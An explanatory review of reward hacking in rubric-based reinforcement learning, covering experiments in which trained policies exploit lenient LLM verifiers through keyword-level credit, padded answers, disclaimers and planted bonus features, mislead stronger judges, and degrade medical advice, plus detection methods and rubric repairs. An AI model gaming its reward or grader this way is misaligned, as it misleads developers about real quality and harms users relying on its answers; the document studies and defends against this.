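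Whether a criterion asks for a topic or a claim depends less on its verb than on what follows the verb. "Mentions" often introduces a topic, but it introduces a complete claim in "Mentions that CT does not require contrast", an example from Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics. Their published rubrics mix topics and claims. The rubric for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene gives 5 points for the correct direction, which is a claim. It gives 4 points for following the instruction to "account for the role of Ksp values", which is closer to a topic. Ksp is a constant that describes how far an ionic compound dissolves, and boric acid isn't ionic. The rubric deducts only 1 point for assuming that Ksp settles the matter, so a lenient verifier could give an answer a net three points for bringing up Ksp and misapplying it. With the weights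 the researchers used in training, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.9 for a pitfall, the deduction would be larger than the credit for the topic.

Penalties can also reward the mention of a topic. The same instructions require every pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A policy can avoid a "Does not mention" penalty by adding a sentence on the subject, even if the sentence is wrong. This may be one reason why removing the pitfalls left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers' own explanation is that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

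When a criterion's wording leaves unclear what earns credit, the verifier's instructions decide. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt tells the verifier to answer "no" if a response misses any part of a criterion, but a single example is enough when the criterion lists several after "such as", "for example" or "including". Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, accepted "paraphrase, implication, or partial coverage".

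The correct paraphrase from the balloon test, "It weighs less than the air it displaces", implies something close to the claim that helium is less dense than air but doesn't state it. A verifier that accepts implication gives the paraphrase 5 points for the claim and 2 for avoiding a false statement, for a reward of 0.7. A verifier that requires the claim to be stated gives it only the 2 points, for a reward of 0.2. The false answer gets a higher reward, 0.3, because it earns 3 points for containing the word "buoyancy".

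## What do models learn when they are trained against rubric verifiers?

A verifier that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may grade much less accurately after a policy has adapted to it for hundreds of training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of the credit a policy gains in training would also be given by a better grader. They then asked whether the answers had improved even where the verdicts were right.

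### A weak verifier, a strong one and a panel

They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The settings were otherwise identical.

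A panel of three frontier models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics. The table compares each verifier's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on answers from the untrained model, as a share of all verdicts.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
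| Same verdict as the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Unearned credit, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Unearned credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Missed credit, medical | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Missed credit, science | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The panel is a stronger reference than GPT-4o-mini, but it is not ground truth. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, the panel's members reached a macro-F1 of .794 to .813. In the two subjects, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, reached .802 and .801, and GPT-4o-mini reached .763 and .745. GPT-OSS-120B therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

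### Credit that the panel rejects

The researchers tested each policy every 25 training steps on 300 new prompts. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which are those the training verifier accepted now but had rejected at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

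Suppose a policy's answer to the balloon question newly earns credit for two criteria, worth 5 and 3 points. If the whole panel rejects only the 5-point one, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, GPT-4o-mini's reward was still rising at the end, but the reward calculated from the three-model panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. By the end of the run, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that none of the panel models could find in the answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the two rewards rose together.

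The exploitation rate is hard to interpret because a verifier that makes random errors will wrongly accept a few new criteria at every test, even if the policy has learned nothing. Once a policy stops improving, a smaller share of its new credit is deserved, so the rate can rise without the verifier making more mistakes. Part of the rise from 39% to 65% may have occurred because the policy stopped improving. The divergence between the two rewards is clearer evidence of reward hacking.

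The rates that Mahmoud and colleagues report are not quite lower bounds. They describe them that way because a single panel model can clear a credit by accepting it, but the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' rejections with a macro-F1 of only about .80, so an expert would have allowed some of the credit that the panel refused.

GPT-4.1 also graded the two medical policies on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. With the weak verifier, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well above where it started. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more credit from the panel but did not avoid the problem, as their exploitation rates under GPT-4o-mini rose by about the same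 amount.

Each configuration had only one training run, so chance could have affected the details. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. This team also worked largely at Scale AI, and the two papers share an author. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard part of HealthBench, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. If GPT-4o-mini were merely more lenient, its scores would be higher throughout, but that would not explain why they rose while Claude's fell.

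Researchers still train with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, because it is cheap. A verifier has to grade every answer at every training step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word.

In school mathematics the correct answers are known, so a policy's true accuracy can be measured without a panel. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small policies against judges that marked solutions as correct or incorrect without a rubric or reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smallest policy raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while its true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose less, from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. The larger judge still accepted a solution that was correct until the final sum, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across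 12 pairs of judges and policies, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −.69).

### How verifiers give credit by mistake

To find out why the verifiers were wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in the four runs where a verifier newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the verifier's and the panel's explanations and described each failure in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into six types. The examples here are invented.

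| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the criterion is missing | 32.9% | States that helium is less dense than air and that the surrounding air pushes the balloon up | "Helium is less dense than air" |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Names three gases that are less dense than air | "Helium and hydrogen" |
| The verifier infers the claim | 17.9% | States that helium is less dense than air | "Helium balloons float upwards" |
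| The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Warns against releasing foil balloons near power lines and explains why | "Never release foil balloons near power lines" |
| A related concept replaces the right one | 8.3% | Names buoyancy as the upward force | "Air resistance pushes the balloon up" |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that helium is less dense than air | "The density of helium makes the balloon rise" |

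The last type is the old problem of giving credit for the right topic without checking the claim. In the most common type, the answer does state part of what the criterion requires. Because the verdict has to be yes or no, a verifier can credit a partial answer only by giving it full credit. Both verifiers had instructions to answer "no" in such cases.

Some of the inferred claims are debatable. The balloon paraphrase, for example, implies the required claim without stating it. Part of the 17.9% may therefore be deserved credit that the panel withheld.

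GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric verification in general rather than weaknesses of one model. The rubrics could also explain the similar mix, because both verifiers graded the same criteria. If many of those criteria have two parts, overlooking a missing part will be a common error whichever model does the grading.

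### Planting a weakness on purpose

GPT-4o-mini has many weaknesses at once, and nobody has a complete list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a known weakness to a judge and watching whether a policy found it. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against its rubric, and a second judge checks for a single feature that has nothing to do with quality:

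reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The four rewarded features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The bonus was 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 otherwise. A bonus for particular words is the simplest form of keyword-level credit.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions, with a bonus for one feature in each run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score fell or stopped rising. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the bonus noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

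| Task | Feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers contained the feature early in training. It is 1 if the feature was equally common in both and below 1 if it was more common in bad answers. In each task, the policy found features with higher odds ratios sooner, probably because training on good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain. A feature that occurs mostly in bad answers becomes rarer at first, so the policy has fewer chances to discover that it earns a bonus.

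Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the rule holds, a policy should exploit relevant vocabulary early, because good answers nearly always contain it. A policy learning to explain balloons will write "dense" more often as its explanations improve, and a verifier that overvalues the word will then reward using it even more.

Tricks that are easier for the policy to perform seem to spread faster once it finds them. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the particular words every time but the fixed layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the slowest trick to spread.

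Learning to exploit the planted bonus usually hurt a policy's real performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bonus scored 47.4. The policies that learned to use the particular words or the blessings kept only part of that gain, scoring 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, and the policy that praised itself fell to 36.1. On a separate test of instruction following, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model.

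The planted bonus is large and perfectly consistent, which a real verifier's bias rarely is, so the exact step numbers are a poor guide to ordinary training. The order in which policies found the features stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

### Noticing when training stops helping

CHERRL's designers know when hacking begins because they planted its cause. A developer usually sees only a rising reward, and consulting a panel of three frontier models every 25 steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs no other grader. Their "self-internalization gap" measures how closely a policy's normal answers resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric.

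The policy first writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy considers each word of those answers, with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, that word contributes log 0.25 − log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the gap. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

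In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at .91 to .97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, a developer watching the gap would have stopped near the right time, while one watching the training reward would have continued to the end.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model's medical answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training never brought the policy's answers without the rubric close to 0.75. The untrained model could already write most of what the criteria required, so it probably spent much of its training learning to predict what a rubric would contain.

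Another approach, tested in CHERRL, uses an agent that reads a sample of a policy's answers from different stages of training, along with their scores, and looks for habits that have become more common. The agent is not given the feature that the second judge rewards. Its best version located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. That is encouraging, but each run contained one strong, planted bias, and the agent hasn't yet been tested on separating several weak ones.

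Neither method would reveal a bad rubric. The self-internalization gap uses an answer written for the rubric as the ideal, so it can only improve as a policy learns to satisfy the rubric, even if the rubric leaves out something important.

### Correct verdicts and worse answers

The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved its HealthBench score by almost half, and its verifier and the panel largely agreed. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

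These majorities mostly concern the same answers. In 432 pairs, neither comparison ended in a tie. In 304 of them, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained one without it. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
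| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and covered more of the rubric's items, which the panel correctly credited. The model had exploited omissions in the rubric rather than errors in applying it.

The comparison without the rubric is also slanted, in this case against the kind of answer that the trained model writes. Its prompt gives the judges instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. The size of the preference is uncertain because no doctors or patients compared the answers, but all three judges agreed on its direction.

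The conflict was also much weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where the criteria come from physicians. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs when it judged with the rubric, and the untrained model in 57% when it judged without it. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

A possible explanation is that rubrics mostly reward additions. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which an answer satisfies by containing something, and absence-based ones, which it satisfies by avoiding errors or unwanted material. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with 1.1% unclassified. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

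| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Particular claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Truth of the whole answer | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

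The first five rows are presence-based and the last two absence-based. Disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without using any information about the case, improved most. Topics improved more than lists, and lists more than particular claims. But half the weight was on particular claims and only 3.3% on topics, so badly worded criteria can't explain most of the problem. A rubric can give points for precise, correct claims without deducting any for a false one that its author did not foresee.

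This explanation rests on correlations. As training went on, answers to the same prompt that satisfied more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of .53) and to contain more false claims (.20). They did not contain a larger proportion of false claims (−.01), which suggests the errors grew mainly because the policy made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rubric with different weights, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

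*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly what such a reward credits. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how an ordinary rubric reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so smaller changes in the reward mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
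| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

This judge gave no credit for just mentioning a topic, so it was stricter than the topic-matching verifier in the balloon example. But it did give credit for names, so a policy could leave out the most important advice, insert a medical term, and still get a higher score.

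Training had the expected effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with three random seeds and tested it on HealthBench with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the physicians' general consensus criteria, which include whether an answer makes an urgent referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the score.

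### Newer verifiers and more favourable results

Other experiments give less reason for alarm. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared 12 training verifiers, including such 2026 models as Gemma 4 and Grok 4.20, on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the trained policies. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench:

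| Training verifier | Agreement with the frontier models (F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | .81 | .37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | .74 | .45 |
| Grok 4.20 | .71 | .46 |
| LFM2 24B | .53 | .34 |
| No training | – | .33 |

A verifier that agreed more often with the frontier models did not always produce a better policy. Averaged over the three subjects, the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B came within about one point (on a 100-point scale) of the best verifier in each test. But very poor verifiers could do serious damage. When the weakest, LFM2 24B, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens (words or parts of words) to about one.

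These results conflict with Mahmoud's less than the title suggests. The HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps, while Mahmoud's policies improved under GPT-4o-mini for about 200 steps of roughly similar size before declining. A cheap verifier may be good enough for a short run but harmful in a long one. The frontier models also graded with rubrics, so their grades could not have exposed a policy that met the criteria with worse answers. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and they report that legal and financial answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit under every verifier.

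A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show how it will affect answer length in training. *Judging the Judges*, an October 2026 paper that shares its title with the earlier one on padded answers, trained the same small model with five judges. GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud's strong verifier, led to the longest answers. When that trained model was limited to 1,024 tokens per answer, 97% of its answers hit the limit, and the model scored 0.208 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266. Much of that loss must come from cutting the answers off, but the judge had done nothing to discourage the model from writing so much.

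Training against a rubric verifier does not always make answers longer, however. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a policy for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. At the best checkpoint, the average rubric score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795 and answers were a third shorter. They chose that checkpoint using the same 81 prompts on which they measured the gain, and a check with a second judge was inconclusive. *Rubricon* (2026) reports gains with a newer verifier, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and tests them against physicians' criteria. But the same model graded the answers in training and in the final test, so the test could not reveal grading errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

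The best evidence for real improvement comes from judges that are not given the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a rubric derived from experts to help train a system that finds documents and writes answers from them. Two judges from other model families, working without the rubric, also rated the system's answers higher after training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the decline in medicine did not extend to every subject. The table gives the share of comparisons in which two judges, again without a rubric, preferred the *untrained* model.

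| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

According to both judges, rubric training clearly improved writing and probably improved dialogue. This makes sense if stories and conversations benefit from more content, while a worried parent needs one correct instruction. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers, so judging without a rubric may not be reliable either.

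Adding judges from different companies does not necessarily solve this either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics against judges without reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other families, and 55% of them were accepted even when judges from three families all had to agree. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained against one judge could learn to mislead the stronger judge that evaluated them. A panel like Mahmoud's can therefore miss the same errors as the training verifier.

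## Which changes to rubrics and verifiers reduce unearned credit?

A stronger verifier removed most of the grading errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but the medical answers still got worse. Most of the repairs that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 keep a cheap verifier and instead change how it reaches a verdict, how the program combines verdicts, the content of the criteria, or which criteria count at a given step.

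### Checking that the evidence is there

A verifier can give credit for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

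One experiment tested how far a verdict depends on the relevant text. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training. One version deleted everything the criterion required and kept the generic remarks, and the other did the reverse. Two training judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic remarks |
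|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first column should be zero. A language model made the edits and may have left in some of the required content, but it would have had to do so in most of the answers to explain the figures. GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit more than two thirds of the time.

Fan and Yoon's repair, MetaRubric, replaces the single verdict with three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The answer gets the lowest of the three:

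credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose the criterion is "States that helium is less dense than air" and the answer is "The density of helium makes the balloon rise". A lenient judge might give the answer a satisfaction score of 0.9. If the judge detects that the comparison with air is missing, it gives a coverage score near zero, and the credit falls to that level.

One model produces all three scores in the same reply, so if it wrongly finds the comparison in the answer when it scores satisfaction, it may make the same mistake when it scores coverage. MetaRubric therefore adds a reward that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is given only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. Scialom and colleagues used similar question-answering rewards for summaries.

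MetaRubric also rewords loose criteria between stages of training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if it improves the judge's agreement with a reference panel on other answers. In the configuration that Fan and Yoon describe in detail, GPT-5.4-mini produces the panel's verdicts and is also the training judge, so the panel could easily make the same mistakes as the judge.

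The clearest test is PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that experts have answered yes, no or maybe. Compared with ordinary rubric training, MetaRubric raised accuracy from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. But the best of three newer variants of the training algorithm GRPO reached 76.6%, 76.6% and 70.8% without MetaRubric, so much of the gain may have little to do with vacuous credit. When Fan and Yoon removed only the evidence checks, the 4B model scored 1.22 points lower on the hard part of HealthBench. Each figure comes from a single training run. Fan and Yoon didn't repeat the deletion test with the new scoring rule, which would have directly measured how much vacuous credit the rule removes.

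### Making criteria hold together

Even with perfect verdicts, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed essential point by collecting easy ones. ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = total weight of the fully satisfied groups / total weight of all groups

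Three answers about the balloon show how this changes scores. Answer A says that helium is denser than air but covers everything else. Answer B gives only the correct explanation. Answer C is also correct but never uses the word "buoyancy".

| Criterion | Weight | Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says helium is less dense than air | 4 | Explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Names buoyancy | 2 | Explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
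| Says a heavy skin can keep the balloon down | 2 | Limits | Yes | No | No |
| Says the balloon stops rising where the air is thin enough | 2 | Limits | Yes | No | No |
| **Weighted sum** | | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Joint groups** | | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives A and B the same score, while joint groups score B higher. But joint groups also give C no credit for a true explanation, which is an old form of missed credit, and C's deficit against the false answer, A, is larger than B's lead over it. The result depends largely on whether "names buoyancy" belongs in the same group as the claim about density.

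Grouping also changes how much reward a policy gains from learning an easy criterion. Suppose the policy gets the density right one time in ten. Under the weighted sum, learning to write "buoyancy" in every answer adds 0.2 to the average reward. Under joint groups, it adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if the two criteria are independent. If the policy instead gets the density right nine times in ten, learning to write the word adds 0.54 under joint groups.

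A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict on it. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids credit for the whole group. This clause can penalize harmful additions to an answer even when no criterion mentions them.

The researchers also tested several other versions of the reward in their medical experiment with Qwen3-4B and scored the answers on the same two sets of HealthBench criteria.

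| Reward in training | Consensus criteria | Specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled and others cut | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in joint groups, not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost on the consensus criteria. But a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one rating did equally well, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that such a rating worked better than a weighted sum. A version of ProRubric with partial credit inside each group scored 36.3. So the loss seems to come from scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. The paper doesn't claim that strict all-or-nothing groups are the best alternative.

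A much simpler change, adding one criterion to every checklist, did almost as well. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised the weighted sum's consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2 and ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1, without lowering the score on the specific criteria. The researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria, but a developer could reasonably use it anyway.

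All of these models still scored below the untrained one on the consensus criteria. The reward remains a sum across groups, so extra material still raises it, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points.

### Rewriting the criteria before training

Neither stricter verdicts nor joint groups help if the rubric leaves something out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the omissions that matter most are those that stop a rubric from distinguishing very good answers from excellent ones. Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

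new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty. With *β* = 0.1, training favours an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0.5 by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. The trained policy therefore mostly writes answers that the reward ranks near the top, so mistakes in ranking bad answers hardly affect it. In their calculations, a reward that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly works almost as well as a perfect reward once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the original model.

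The proof assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards. Keyword-level credit breaks this assumption because a paraphrase can be as good as the reference answer and still score very differently. The result is therefore a reason to look at the top of the reward range, but it may not hold for real rubrics.

GPT-4.1 improves a rubric by comparing two strong answers and turning their differences into criteria. The program can then rescore a pool of answers with the new rubric, take the top two and repeat. The table shows how policies trained on the resulting medical rubrics scored on HealthBench, and how often GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to Qwen3-8B's.

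| Rubric | HealthBench score | Preferred to Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 0.300 | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 0.291 | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 0.316 | 26.5% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 0.351 | 34.4% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the better rubrics reduced over-optimization in longer runs. They used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the preferences, so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison. This means that a blind spot in GPT-4.1 can't be detected from the preference figures.

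Excellent answers show what a rubric should reward but reveal little about how a policy might cheat. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding and fixing these weaknesses. A language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the verifier gives the answer full marks, a judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the answer really has a serious defect. Another model then repairs the rubric, and the system keeps the repair only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. RubricArmor looks for weaknesses before training begins, whereas ETS added its advisory for BABEL essays only after outsiders had fooled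 e-rater.

On the balloon question, testing the rubric with an answer that reverses the correct claim about density could lead the rubric's writer to require that claim instead of accepting any mention of density.

The researchers measured rubric quality by testing how often each rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Rubrics written straight from the question did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail*'s method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, perhaps because criteria based on some of the imagined defects would have penalized good answers. The average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one set of questions, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

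Policies trained on these rubrics did better too. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.9 before training, 30.0 after training with *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics and 32.2 with RubricArmor's. Policies trained with RubricArmor also had the highest length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. *Rubric Armor* calls this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. It is indirect because the researchers didn't check whether the trained policies had found new ways around the rubrics. The same language model also attacked the rubrics, judged the defects and repaired them, so a defect it can't detect stays in the rubric.

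### Updating the criteria during training

A policy can develop habits during training that nobody anticipated. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini updates the rubric at each step. It compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and adds criteria for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. With eight pairs of answers per question, this gives about eight new criteria.

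In one example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can suggest a criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits. Adding a genuine criterion lowers this limit, but the proof doesn't provide a way to determine whether a new criterion is genuine.

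Starting from human-written rubrics, the method improved results by up to 8% over training on those rubrics unchanged. The tests included GPQA, whose questions have fixed answers, and held-out questions with human-written rubrics that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the policy couldn't raise its scores on those questions just by satisfying criteria that o3-mini had added.

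The method can't detect a fault that the current and earlier policies share, because it relies on differences between their answers. Fan and Yoon also warn that a rubric revised from a policy's answers may drift towards whatever the policy already does. MetaRubric is meant to prevent this by checking each revision against the original requirement.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web. Its instructions require the model to mark the exact wording of each non-trivial claim and attach the retrieved passage that supports it. This should help reduce unearned credit, since a grader can compare each claim with text the model didn't write.

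### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues (a different team from RubricArmor's), removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. It doesn't change the criteria themselves or the verdicts on them. The method scores all 16 answers to a question with the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable.

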